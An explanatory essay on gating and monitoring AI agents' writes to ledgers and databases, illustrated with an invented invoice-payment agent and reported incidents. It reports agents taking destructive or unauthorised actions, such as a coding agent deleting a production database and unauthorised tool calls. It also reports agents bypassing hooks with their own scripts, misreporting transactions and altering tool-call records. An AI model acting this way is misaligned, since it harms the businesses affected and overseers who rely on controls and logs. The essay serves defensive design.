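# Real-time interrupts that stop AI agents before their actions enter a system of record

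## What it means to stop an action before it commits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The model decides which actions to take, how many and in what order while the program runs, so the same agent may take different steps on the same task from one run to the next (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, 2026). Companies now let such agents write to systems of record, the databases an organisation treats as authoritative, such as its financial ledger or customer list. A real-time interrupt checks those writes before they become final and can refuse or delay them. The more familiar safeguard is the audit log, a lasting record of what the agent did and what anyone decided about it, which people or programs read afterwards.

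In this example, a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, posts the matching entries to the ledger and pays the supplier. It pays about 2,000 invoices a day. About ten of those payments (0.5%) are for the wrong amount, go to the wrong bank account or cover an invoice that the company has already paid. The company, these figures and the sums of money below are invented.

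### One payment, from the model's output to the bank

An office-furniture supplier sends an invoice for $4,200, and the model misreads it as $42,000. The model outputs only text, part of which is a tool call, a structured request for software to do something. This one asks the payment service to pay $42,000 to a named supplier, at a given account, against a given invoice number. No money has moved yet, and no record outside the agent has changed. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, calls an agent's output at this stage a proposal, and gives it no standing until some authority outside the agent admits it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the line between the model's decision and the event in the world the "execution boundary" and treats it as the only place where enforcement is possible.

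One easily overlooked exception is sending confidential data across a trust boundary. Salas counts this as an effect in its own right, even when the tool call looks like a lookup, because nobody can undo the disclosure. If the payments agent checks a supplier's bank details with an outside service, those details have left the company before any payment begins.

The tool call now reaches the payment service, which accepts it, writes an instruction to its own database and queues the instruction for the bank. The action commits for the first time at this point. An action commits when it becomes durable or visible to others, after which people can correct it but no longer withhold it. The term comes from database engineering. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect, in which case the transaction commits, or leave no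 trace, in which case it aborts. Only another transaction can change the effects of one that has committed. The company can still cancel the instruction while it is in the queue, but the cancellation is a second action and has to arrive before the queue program sends the instruction to the bank.

The agent next posts to a double-entry ledger, which records every transaction as equal debits and credits so that a missing half shows up as an imbalance. The agent debits $42,000 to accounts payable (what the company owes its suppliers) and credits $42,000 to cash. Both halves carry the same wrong figure, so the books still balance. This is another commit, because the cash forecast, the month-end report and any other agent that reads the ledger can now pick up the false balance. Gray notes that accountants never alter the books; they annotate the error and add a new entry that offsets it. Any such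 offsetting action is called compensation, and a refund is another example.

Two more commits follow at the bank. The first happens when the bank accepts the instruction, because the payment is then in another organisation's records. The second is settlement, when the money reaches the supplier. Between the two, how easily the company can recall the payment depends on the payment system. After settlement, getting the money back depends mostly on the recipient's goodwill. Gray described a class of "real" actions that nobody can undo, with cash dispensers and airplane wings as his examples. A transfer to a fraudster's account is almost as final, whereas an honest furniture supplier can send the money back.

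One intended payment has thus committed four times, in three sets of records. It can also commit more often than intended. If the payment service accepts the instruction but its reply gets lost, the agent may try again. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns that even a valid retry can then commit the payment a second time, so permission to pay does not guarantee that the payment happens only once. Salas's remedy is to give each intended effect its own identity, so that a repeated request gets back the earlier verdict and sends no second payment.

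"Before it commits" must therefore specify which commit. A stop before the payment service accepts the tool call leaves nothing to clean up. A stop after the ledger posting but before the payment reaches the bank saves the $42,000 but leaves a false entry to reverse. Once the money has settled, the payment can only be compensated for. An in-band interrupt stops the action in the write path, before the commit that matters, and holds it there until a verdict arrives.

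### The monitor, the gate and the event stream

An interrupt has two parts. The monitor is the program that evaluates the proposed payment, and the gate is the point in the write path that lets the payment through only if it passes that evaluation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between mediation (observing an action and evaluating it against policy) and enforcement (blocking, changing or reversing it). It recommends observing everywhere, even at points where the system would never block anything, because earlier observations inform later evaluations. The paper gives a design argument for this and no measurements, but the payments agent shows why it is plausible. A $4,200 payment to a regular supplier looks ordinary unless the monitor has a record that somebody changed the supplier's bank account an hour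 earlier.

Such earlier facts usually reach the monitor through an event stream, an ordered, growing log that programs can read as events arrive, such as an invoice being received, bank details being changed or a payment being requested. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* describes a long-standing distinction in network security between inline sensors, which traffic must pass through and which can therefore block an attack, and passive sensors, which see only a copy of the traffic. A monitor that only reads events from the payment service is a passive sensor. It may raise an alarm within milliseconds, perhaps in time for someone to cancel the instruction before it reaches the bank, but by then the payment service has already committed it.

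*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), a firewall for agents' tool calls, can allow a call, block it, or mark it as pending, which makes the agent wait for a human reviewer. A pending call is on hold, meaning that the system has recorded the action as pending and someone can still release or cancel it. A hold is the natural response to the $42,000 payment. The sum is ten times the supplier's usual bill, which is suspicious but not conclusive, and a clerk with the invoice can settle the matter in a minute.

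Quarantine applies to the agent itself, cutting it off from tools, credentials and other agents while people examine its past and pending actions. If the agent misreads the decimal point on every invoice that uses a certain template, holding one payment doesn't prevent the same error in the next. Quarantine halts the whole run, including the correct payments.

### Preventive and detective controls

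Interrupts and audit logs differ in the same way as two kinds of control that accountants distinguished long before AI agents existed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies in the United States. Its standard on internal control over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, divides controls into preventive and detective. A preventive control aims to keep an error or fraud that could distort the financial statements from occurring, while a detective control aims to find one that has already occurred. McGraw Hill's *Key Terms*, an auditing glossary, gives the bank reconciliation as its example of a detective control, in which someone compares the company's cash records with the bank's statement.

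An in-band interrupt is a preventive control, while an audit log is a detective one. Kaptein and colleagues use almost the same terms for agents. They write that an engine that evaluates each proposed action before execution can prevent violations, while one that receives the logs afterwards is "purely detective". Deloitte's *Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer* likewise classifies companies' security-log systems as detective because they find problems only after the fact.

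| | In-band interrupt | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the payment service accepts the instruction | After the commit, from seconds later to the month-end |
| What it can still change | Whether the payment happens at all | Only what comes next: a reversing entry, a request for a refund, a better rule |
| What it costs when wrong | A correct payment waits or fails; a missed error goes on to the bank | A false alarm takes up an investigator's time; a missed error stays in the books |
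| What it proves afterwards | That a check ran and reached a given verdict, provided the gate records it | What happened, provided the record is complete and nobody has altered it |

Delay makes the audit log expensive in the invented company. If someone reconciles the bank account once a month, about 200 wrong payments commit over twenty working days before anyone checks, and the oldest is by then four weeks old.

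The typical drawback of an interrupt is the false stop, where the gate blocks or holds a correct action. Yuan and colleagues ran AEGIS on 500 harmless tool calls, and it wrongly flagged six (1.2%), all legitimate database queries whose form resembled an attack. That rate can't be assumed to hold for supplier payments, which are a different kind of call, but it gives a sense of scale. At 1.2%, the gate would stop about 24 correct payments a day to catch at most ten wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a late payment costs compared with a wrong one, and the answer differs by type of action.

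Kaptein and colleagues treat checking before execution as the target and checking logs as the fallback when interception is impossible, for instance when a company rents an agent from a supplier that exposes its logs but provides no way to intervene. This ranking is surely right for the $42,000 payment, since a log entry cannot bring the money back. The PCAOB's standard does not rank the two approaches and notes that effective control often combines them. There is good reason to follow the standard here, because a check before execution cannot reveal actions that bypassed it.

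Salas illustrates this with a small experiment in which local programs replayed recorded proposals. When every action went through the gate, 18 authorised commands produced 18 outside effects. Salas then let a program with its own direct credential bypass the gate, which produced eight more effects. Comparing the outside service's journal with the gate's records revealed all eight, but it prevented none of them and worked only because the outside journal was complete.

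Interception and auditing also support each other. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that interception is one of the main things that make later auditing feasible, because the gate can issue a signed and timestamped record of the proposed action, the policy check, and whether the action was blocked or allowed. Unlike an ordinary payment log, which shows only the payments that happened, a gate's log also shows which payments were blocked and why.

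*Runtime Control for AI Agents* claims only that such a record shows that a current decision permitted the dispatch. The record does not establish that the payment took place, or that it took place only once, so the company still needs the bank statement. A bank statement with no wrong payments does not prove that the gate works, because the gate may have stopped every wrong payment or the agent may have attempted none. Under AS 2201, auditors must test a control directly and cannot infer its effectiveness from the absence of errors.

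### Two meanings of "band"

The literature uses "in-band" and "out-of-band" in ways that seem contradictory because "band" has two meanings. In "in-band interrupt", the band is the path of the write, so a payment has to pass through the gate on its way to the payment service. In *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (2026), Akidau, Rockwood and other engineers at the data company Redpanda use "band" to mean the channel that the agent itself reads and writes. A rule in the agent's prompt is in-band in their sense, and they distrust it because the model may misread it or an attacker may plant text that overrides it. An out-of-band rule sits in the infrastructure. In their example, a counter in the gateway enforces a limit of ten trades an hour regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions.

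In terms of the write path, *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an in-band interrupt, although it calls its method "out-of-band policy enforcement". The check sits between the agent and the system it is trying to change, and held calls wait there on a channel that the agent cannot read or forge.

Stopping an action before it commits raises two separate questions, whether the write has to pass through the check and whether the check is out of the agent's reach. An instruction in the payments agent's prompt never to pay more than $10,000 without asking fails on both counts. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites a test that suggests how badly such instructions can fail. Agents made unauthorised tool calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restrained them, and 4% to 37% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. The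 rate fell to zero when a separate program filtered the list of tools before the agent received it.

A check inside the agent's own code can block a write, but Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write code could in principle bypass it. A program that reads the audit log is beyond the agent's reach, but it cannot stop a payment. A sound gate is in-band for the write, meaning the write must pass through it, and out-of-band for the agent, meaning the agent cannot alter or bypass it.

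## Choosing which actions to stop and which to log and correct

Once every write passes through a gate, the company still has to decide what the gate should do with each kind of write. The company can start by sorting the agent's actions into four groups.

| Group | What happens to the action | Example from the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The gate always refuses it | Changing a supplier's bank details |
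| Held for a verdict | It waits until the monitor or a person approves it | Paying a supplier |
| Allowed with logging | It commits at once, and someone checks the record later | Moving an expense from one internal account to another |
| Read-only | It changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up a ledger balance |

Even when every payment is held for approval, a clerk reviews only the doubtful ones, because the monitor clears most payments in a fraction of a second.

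The groups apply to actions, and one tool can perform actions from several groups. The tool that moves an expense between internal accounts could also post to a quarter whose results investors have already seen, which the company would want to hold or forbid. Read-only access is the simplest to enforce because the company can give the agent a database login without write permission. A lookup that sends a supplier's bank details to an outside service doesn't belong in the read-only group.

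### Stakes, reversibility and what the agent can do

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives three factors for deciding how much real-time checking an agent needs. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. The report rates them as high for access to sensitive financial data and low for scheduling. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing and combining tools for itself or keeping a memory between sessions.

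These factors are a sensible start, but the examples are too broad. Partnership on AI lists initiating a financial transaction as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending messages. But if the transaction is a transfer between two accounts in the company's own ledger, an accountant can reverse it in minutes.

The opposite mistake, treating a dangerous action as easy to reverse, is easier to make. Changing a supplier's bank details is a one-line database edit that anyone with access can undo, but until someone does, every payment to that supplier goes to the new account. The company has to judge reversibility by what a write leads to and how soon, and by that measure this edit is among the most dangerous actions the agent could take.

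An agent's affordances determine how many of its errors the company can foresee. An agent with a fixed list of tools can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and the company can write a rule for most of them. If the agent can also write its own code and remember last week's invoices, more of its errors will be unforeseen. Partnership on AI expects failures in such agents to be subtler and to cascade from step to step, and it recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

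### The arithmetic of stopping

The choice between holding an action and merely logging it comes down to comparing two average costs. Stopping pays when

error rate × share caught × harm left after later correction > share of correct actions × false-stop rate × cost of a false stop

The left side is the loss that the gate prevents, averaged over all actions of that type. "Harm left after later correction" is the harm that would remain if the company let an error commit and then repaired it as well as it could, plus the cost of the repair. The right side is the loss that the gate causes by stopping correct actions.

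Suppose a company's AI agent makes 2,000 payments a day, of which 0.5% are wrong, and a monitor stops 90% of the wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones. Each wrong payment that goes through loses the company an average of $2,000 that it never recovers, and each false stop costs $15 in a clerk's time and the supplier's annoyance. With these illustrative figures, the monitor prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.9 × $2,000, or $9.00 per payment, while false stops cost 0.995 × 0.01 × $15, or about $0.15 per payment. Over a day, the monitor prevents $18,000 of losses at a cost of about $300.

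For an internal posting that costs $40 to reverse, the left side falls to $0.18, while the right side stays at $0.15. At these rates, the two sides are equal when the harm is about $33, so stopping is clearly right for the payment but barely right for the posting.

The three-cent margin is too small to rely on, and it would vanish at AEGIS's false-stop rate of 1.2%. The inequality also leaves out the cost of running the monitor, which Partnership on AI warns can be about as much as running the agent. It also omits the clerk's time on errors that the gate stops correctly. At $15 per error, that time adds almost $0.07 per posting, which makes logging cheaper. I would therefore let the agent make such postings and check them afterwards.

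The error rate is the estimate most likely to be wrong, but holding payments would be worthwhile even if the estimate were far too high. If the agent made errors a tenth as often as the company thinks, holding payments would still prevent $0.90 of harm for every $0.15 it cost. At that error rate, the benefit of holding the posting would fall to less than two cents.

Whether to forbid an action depends on whether the errors the gate misses cost more than having a person do the work. For payments, the 10% of errors that the gate misses cost an average of $1.00 per payment, which is probably less than a clerk would cost to make the payment by hand. But if 1% of requests to change a supplier's bank details come from fraudsters, the monitor detects half of these, and each one it misses costs $40,000, the average loss is $200 per request even with the gate. Having a clerk phone the supplier costs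 perhaps $20, so the agent shouldn't make these changes.

The average loss can also be small even when the largest possible loss is one the company could not survive. A business with $300,000 in the bank can't sensibly treat a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing all of it as a cost of $30. The largest payments therefore belong in the held group, even if their average loss is small.

### An $81 trillion error that stayed inside the bank

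In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported the episode in the Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, drawing on an internal account and people familiar with it. The error was human and involved no AI agent, but it is a test of whether a large enough sum always justifies a stop.

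In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee failed to delete the zeros. A second official, assigned to check the entry, also missed them, and the bank processed it at the start of the next business day.

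Ninety minutes after the posting, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup. It told the newspaper that its "detective controls promptly identified the inputting error between two Citi ledger accounts". It added that its controls "would have also stopped any funds leaving the bank", which would be prevention in the accountants' sense. The episode didn't test that second claim, because nobody tried to move the money out of the bank.

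Correcting the error later was enough here because both accounts were on Citigroup's own books and someone noticed before anyone had spent the money. The size of the sum probably helped too, since an extra $81,000 might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Ninety minutes would be a long time in a company where other programs act on the ledger. If a second agent pays out whatever balance it finds there, a false credit can become a real payment within seconds. Postings that trigger payments automatically should therefore wait for a verdict, even if the postings are easy to reverse.

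The sanctions screen had stopped legitimate payments, and the attempt to work around that false stop led to the $81 trillion entry. My $15 figure for a false stop leaves out the cost of such errors, because it assumes that the clerk who deals with the stop makes no new mistake.

In 2020, Citigroup had mistakenly sent $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics group Revlon. That was one ninety-thousandth of the later sum, but the money went to outsiders who were already in a bitter dispute over the debt, and the consequences were far worse. According to Gandel and Franklin, the payout led to the removal of the bank's chief executive, large fines and regulatory orders to fix its controls.

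### A transfer that nobody could recall

Unlike in the Revlon case, a transfer on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls, may have no known recipient and no court to appeal to. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that harm done there is uniquely difficult to reverse, whether it comes from error, misuse or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. It adds that a harmful smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, cannot be removed and may keep doing damage far into the future.

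In February 2026 an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency. The evidence is weaker than for Citigroup because the explanation comes from the agent's operator, Nik Pash. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) includes the transfer as a case and cites Pash's post, which put it at about 52 million tokens worth some $450,000. *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, on the cryptocurrency news site SolanaFloor, gives slightly different figures and notes that some traders suspected a publicity stunt.

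According to Pash, a stranger on X asked the agent for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent meant to send about $300. Its previous session had crashed, and the new one still had the agent's notes on its identity and habits but had lost the conversation that included its wallet balance. The agent bought a few tokens to give away, checked its wallet, mistook the 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000, a fraction of their quoted value, probably because there were too few buyers.

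It hardly matters which of those values goes into the inequality, because with the payments agent's rates and a harm of only $40,000, a gate would prevent an average of $180 of loss per transfer. A simple rule outside the agent that refused any gift above $500 would have blocked this one without any information about the crash. According to SolanaFloor, Pash had focused more on giving the agent desires and autonomy than on guardrails.

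An agent sometimes reports that a transaction has failed when it has gone through. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) includes this in its list of failures, which it draws from a deployed wallet agent that had made 108 live writes to public blockchains. An operator who believed such a report might well send the money again.

### Why US banks barred outside agents

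In October 2026 several large US financial firms had to choose which actions to stop and which to log and correct for agents they had neither built nor inspected. Customers were giving their usernames and passwords to personal assistants such as Meta's Muse, which then logged in as those customers.

The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup refused to let outside agents log in to customers' accounts but still allow read-only access through approved data-sharing services. It also reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to move clients' money and is developing connections that would only let agents view information. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reported that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out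 who is liable for payments they authorise, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

By contrast, Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced terms, effective 24 November, that let the bank treat an agent's requests as the customer's own. The bank also reserved the right to block particular tools.

The firms gave several reasons. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called outside agents "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", as quoted in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, wanted "control over authentication and the experience", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) cites an Axios report in which a senior bank official said banks have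 trouble telling whether activity comes from an agent the customer authorised or one that has gone rogue.

That last reason is the strongest because it rules out both middle groups, holding and logging. A monitor at the bank can't usefully judge a transfer without a record of what the customer asked the agent to do. Logging doesn't help much either. The National Law Review points out that an agent using a customer's password leaves no separate audit trail, so the bank's records attribute its actions to the customer. That leaves the bank with forbidding transfers and permitting reads. Bank of America's proposal for human approval would make holding workable again, because the customer would judge the transfer.

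Banks also have a commercial motive for the bans, because agents could move idle cash out of accounts that pay almost no interest. The National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which drew on Reuters and Axios, found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and CBS News reported that the agents were largely following their users' instructions. The bans show that banks found the risk hard to control, but they are weak evidence of how often agents get payments wrong.

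They are also a poor precedent for the company with the payments agent. The company runs the agent, so it can give the agent its own login and check each payment against the invoice and the purchase order. It can also hold a payment that a bank could only refuse.

In November, TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reported that Citibank, PNC and Citizens had made customers responsible for whatever their third-party agents do, including mistakes. If the company's own bank applied such terms to business accounts, the company would have to assume the bank would refund nothing when estimating its unrecovered harm.

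### What only a log can do

A gate can only apply tests that someone has already devised. Suppose the payments agent starts recording delivery charges as furniture. Every supplier is paid the right amount and the books balance, so no payment check flags the entries. Three months later the furniture budget is overspent, and an accountant goes back through the entries to find out why. Similarly, the Citigroup employee who caught the error did so by noticing odd balances after two people had approved the entry.

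Logs also let people reconstruct a decision. The blockchain recorded how many tokens Lobstar Wilde sent and to whom, but not why the agent had sent them all. Pash relied on the history of the agent's sessions to explain that. To explain a wrong supplier payment, the company would similarly need the invoice as the agent read it, any notes the agent carried over from earlier work and the approval it relied on.

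Ordinary logs often lack these details. Hua and colleagues built a system that pays compensation when an agent breaks a promise, and it must establish the breach from recorded actions alone. They tested it on three sets of simulated tasks, with 709 runs in which an agent broke a rule or carried out an attacker's instructions. The system found a violation in 63.6% of those runs. The researchers then changed two of the three test environments to record facts such as the user's permission as structured data, rather than only in the conversation. Detection rose to 79.8%, while false alarms on clean runs rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

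Detection improved most for customer-service agents, from below 20% for both models tested to around 60%. All of these checks looked for breaches of rules written in advance, so the experiment measures how well a log can prove a known kind of violation, not how well people find unexpected ones.

A log is useful evidence only if the agent can't rewrite it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Keeping a tamper-evident record outside the agent's control is less disruptive than a false stop. In Hua and colleagues' system, it added less than 80 milliseconds per tool call and cost under a cent in fees. The company can therefore log held and forbidden actions as well as those it lets through.

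Records kept over months show patterns that a single case would not. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and thirteen in 2023, according to an internal report seen by Gandel and Franklin. The bank recovered the money each time, so any one of them might have seemed like a lucky escape. Several former regulators and bank risk managers told the reporters that near misses of that size were unusual in the industry.

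The payments company also needs such records because its 0.5% error rate and 90% catch rate began as guesses. It can calculate the false-stop rate from the gate's records by counting the stopped payments that a clerk later released. Someone has to check a sample of approved payments to estimate how many errors the gate missed. After a few months, the company can put the measured rates into the inequality and move actions from one group to another.

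Logging an action and correcting it later assumes that someone can act on what the log reveals. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that carry memory and other records from one task to the next, and only 27 of the works (6%) exposed a way to roll back to an earlier state. The paper describes its collection as a scoped map of the literature, not a full census, and it doesn't show how many companies can reverse a ledger entry. It does suggest that researchers have given much less attention to undoing an agent's work than to helping it remember.

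A reversing entry may correct the ledger but leave the wrong rule for delivery charges in the payments agent's memory, so the agent will repeat the error on the next invoice. Before the company lets a type of posting commit without a verdict, it should deliberately make an incorrect posting of that type in a test system and measure how long it takes to correct both the books and the agent.

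## Putting the check where every write must pass

Sorting actions into forbidden, held and logged doesn't affect a write that never reaches the gate. The payments company has to find a point that every payment goes through, whichever program sends it. Security engineers have had a standard for such points since 1972.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer on which some of them could run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel that planned for a hostile user who had already logged in. The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

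Complete mediation is the requirement that a check run on every access. Anderson concluded from this that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and must be as tamper-proof and as easy to verify as the check itself.

A Honeywell computer of the time, running an operating system called GCOS III, failed this standard. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system was too large to serve as the check itself, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had already broken into it.

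An AI agent resembles the panel's hostile user even when nobody has attacked it, because it has a valid login and can often write and run code. The size requirement is the hardest to meet, since a monitor may rely on a language model that nobody can test completely, so the company can keep the gate separate from the monitor. The gate only has to confirm that an approval exists for the payment, with the same amount and account, and refuse everything else. A program that does this can be short enough to test thoroughly. The gate guarantees that every payment had a verdict, though the verdict may be wrong.

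### A deletion with no gate in its path

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database and its backups on 24 April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent deleted both with one call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect cars.

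The agent used an access token, which works like a password for programs. PocketOS had created the token for routine command-line work and did not realise that it also gave access to the production system, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane also complained that Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data.

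Most of this is Crane's account, but a Railway employee confirmed the main technical point. The employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about data a different customer lost on 13 April, that a deletion sent through Railway's API (its interface for programs) was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the web dashboard. Railway therefore had a hold only on the route that people usually took. Abdelwahab had published a simplified version of the code on Railway's blog, in which delayed deletion is the default.

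Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of Railway's own post. Because the delay is inside Railway's delete function, it covers every caller, including future programs, whereas a check inside PocketOS's agent would have protected only that customer from that agent.

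### Four positions for the gate

A payment passes through several programs between the model and the ledger, and the company could put a gate at any of four points. More information about the reason for the payment is available close to the agent, but a gate close to the ledger is harder to bypass.

| Position | What it can examine | What gets round it by accident | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
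| Hook inside the agent's process | The tool call, the model's responses and the agent's stated reasons | A script the agent writes, or a new agent whose developer forgot the hook | The developer of every agent |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Every tool call that goes through it, from any connected agent | A program with its own password for the payment service | Whoever runs the tools and issues their passwords |
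| Message broker | Every proposed payment on the stream, in order | An old nightly import that writes straight to the ledger | Every program that proposes payments, and the program that posts them |
| The ledger itself | Every posting, and the balances it would change | A payment that someone enters on the bank's website | The ledger's owner or supplier |

A hook is a function that runs automatically at a set moment inside the agent's program. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the manual for one agent-building toolkit, describes hooks that run before each tool call. They can allow, refuse or alter the call, send it back to the model with feedback, or pause it for a person's approval. Hooks run in the order the developer registers them, and each receives the call as the earlier ones left it. The payment check should therefore come last. Otherwise, a later hook could change the amount, and the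 agent would send a payment different from the one that was checked.

Redpanda, a data company whose engineers also distrust rules in prompts, argues in *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026) that an agent can bypass a hook by calling the underlying API. Kaptein and colleagues likewise object that agents can bypass hooks. Redpanda sells an alternative, but its objection is sound, and an agent can do this without malicious intent. If the payment tool returns an error, an agent that can run code may write a short script to call the payment service directly, simply to finish the job.

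A gate in the ledger applies to every agent, script and clerk that posts an entry, but it can check only the entry itself. If an agent posts a balanced $42,000 entry for a $4,200 invoice, the gate can't detect the error. In the payments company, the gate would also act too late, because the agent instructs the payment service before it posts to the ledger. The company would have to reverse that order so that the payment service pays only what the ledger has accepted.

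### AEGIS as a tool gateway

The tool-call firewall AEGIS has four components: a layer inside the agent's program that intercepts tool calls, a separate gateway that evaluates them, a tamper-evident audit log, and a dashboard where people review held calls. Adding one line to the agent's code modifies the libraries the agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and suspends the agent until the gateway returns a decision. Yuan and colleagues have versions for 14 agent frameworks.

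The gateway first extracts all the text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it treats the call as suspicious. It then searches the text for 22 patterns in seven categories, such as commands injected into a database query or personal data being sent out. It gives the contents of the arguments more weight than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't pass under a harmless name. Finally, the gateway applies the company's own rules, each written as a template that the arguments must fit. The $42,000 payment would match none of the built-in patterns because it contains no attack, but a company rule could set a maximum amount.

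Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment, AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These figures are approximate because a chart in the paper gives slightly different values. A gateway elsewhere on the network would take longer. The delay is small compared with the one to thirty seconds that the researchers say a model typically takes to respond. Across the company's 2,000 daily payments, it would total about 17 seconds.

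That speed depends on simple checks. A monitor that looks up a purchase order or calls a second model will be slower. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test set, but Yuan and colleagues built the set from known techniques and acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants.

The more serious limit is that AEGIS does not provide complete mediation. The gateway makes the decision, but only on calls that the modified library sends to it. Yuan and colleagues state that AEGIS does not defend against calls made outside that library, a weakness it shares with hooks.

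The company can close the gap by giving the payment service's password only to the gateway, so that a script that skips the library can't pay anyone. Redpanda's product works partly this way. It keeps the passwords for outside model providers in its own store, so agents never hold them. The company would have to be thorough, because PocketOS's agent needed only one overlooked token, which was stored on disk, according to daily.dev's summary.

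The same caution applies to any product advertised as having full coverage. Redpanda's post warns that a governed path is only as strong as its least-covered segment, and that the covered segments don't show whether there is a leak elsewhere. A diagram of the approved route won't show such leaks either, so to find them the company has to list every password that can move money and every program that holds one.

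### Why a change feed is too late

Many companies already publish their databases' changes as an event stream, a technique called change data capture. A monitor that reads this stream can check every write to the database, whichever program made it. However, each write appears in the stream only after it has been committed, so the monitor can detect a bad write but can't stop it.

Suppose the payment service records the $42,000 instruction, the feed reports it five milliseconds later, and the monitor needs another 50 milliseconds to find the error. Whether the company can cancel in time depends on when another program sends the instruction to the bank. If that program runs once an hour, there will probably be time, but if it sends each instruction immediately, the money may be on its way before the monitor finishes. A faster monitor makes it more likely that the company can cancel in time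 but doesn't guarantee it. A ledger posting may leave no time at all, since other programs can read the false balance as soon as the posting commits.

The company could instead make the sending program wait for an approval. It could then keep using the change feed, because the record in the payment service's database would be only a request and would no longer trigger a payment by itself. An ordinary change feed is too late because nothing downstream waits for the monitor.

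### Putting the command on the stream first

A more direct solution is to have the agent write its request to a stream before any system of record changes. The request is a command describing what the agent wants done, whereas the change feed records what has already happened.

*Online Event Processing* (Kleppmann, Beresford and Svingen, 2019) shows how to build a payment system using append-only logs. Programs can add messages to the end of such a log but cannot edit existing ones. Apache Kafka, a widely used message broker, provides these logs, which it calls topics. To transfer money, a customer appends a payment request with a unique ID to the log of the paying account. This request is a command, meaning that it records only an intention. A program called the payment executor reads the request, checks the balance, and appends the actual payment events if it approves.

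For the payments agent, the order would be:

1. The agent writes the complete payment, with an ID, to a topic for proposed payments.
2. The monitor reads the proposal and compares it with the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's history.
3. If the monitor approves, it copies the complete payment, with the same ID, to a topic for approved payments. It sends doubtful ones to a clerk.
4. A posting program reads the approved topic, posts the entry to the ledger and instructs the bank.

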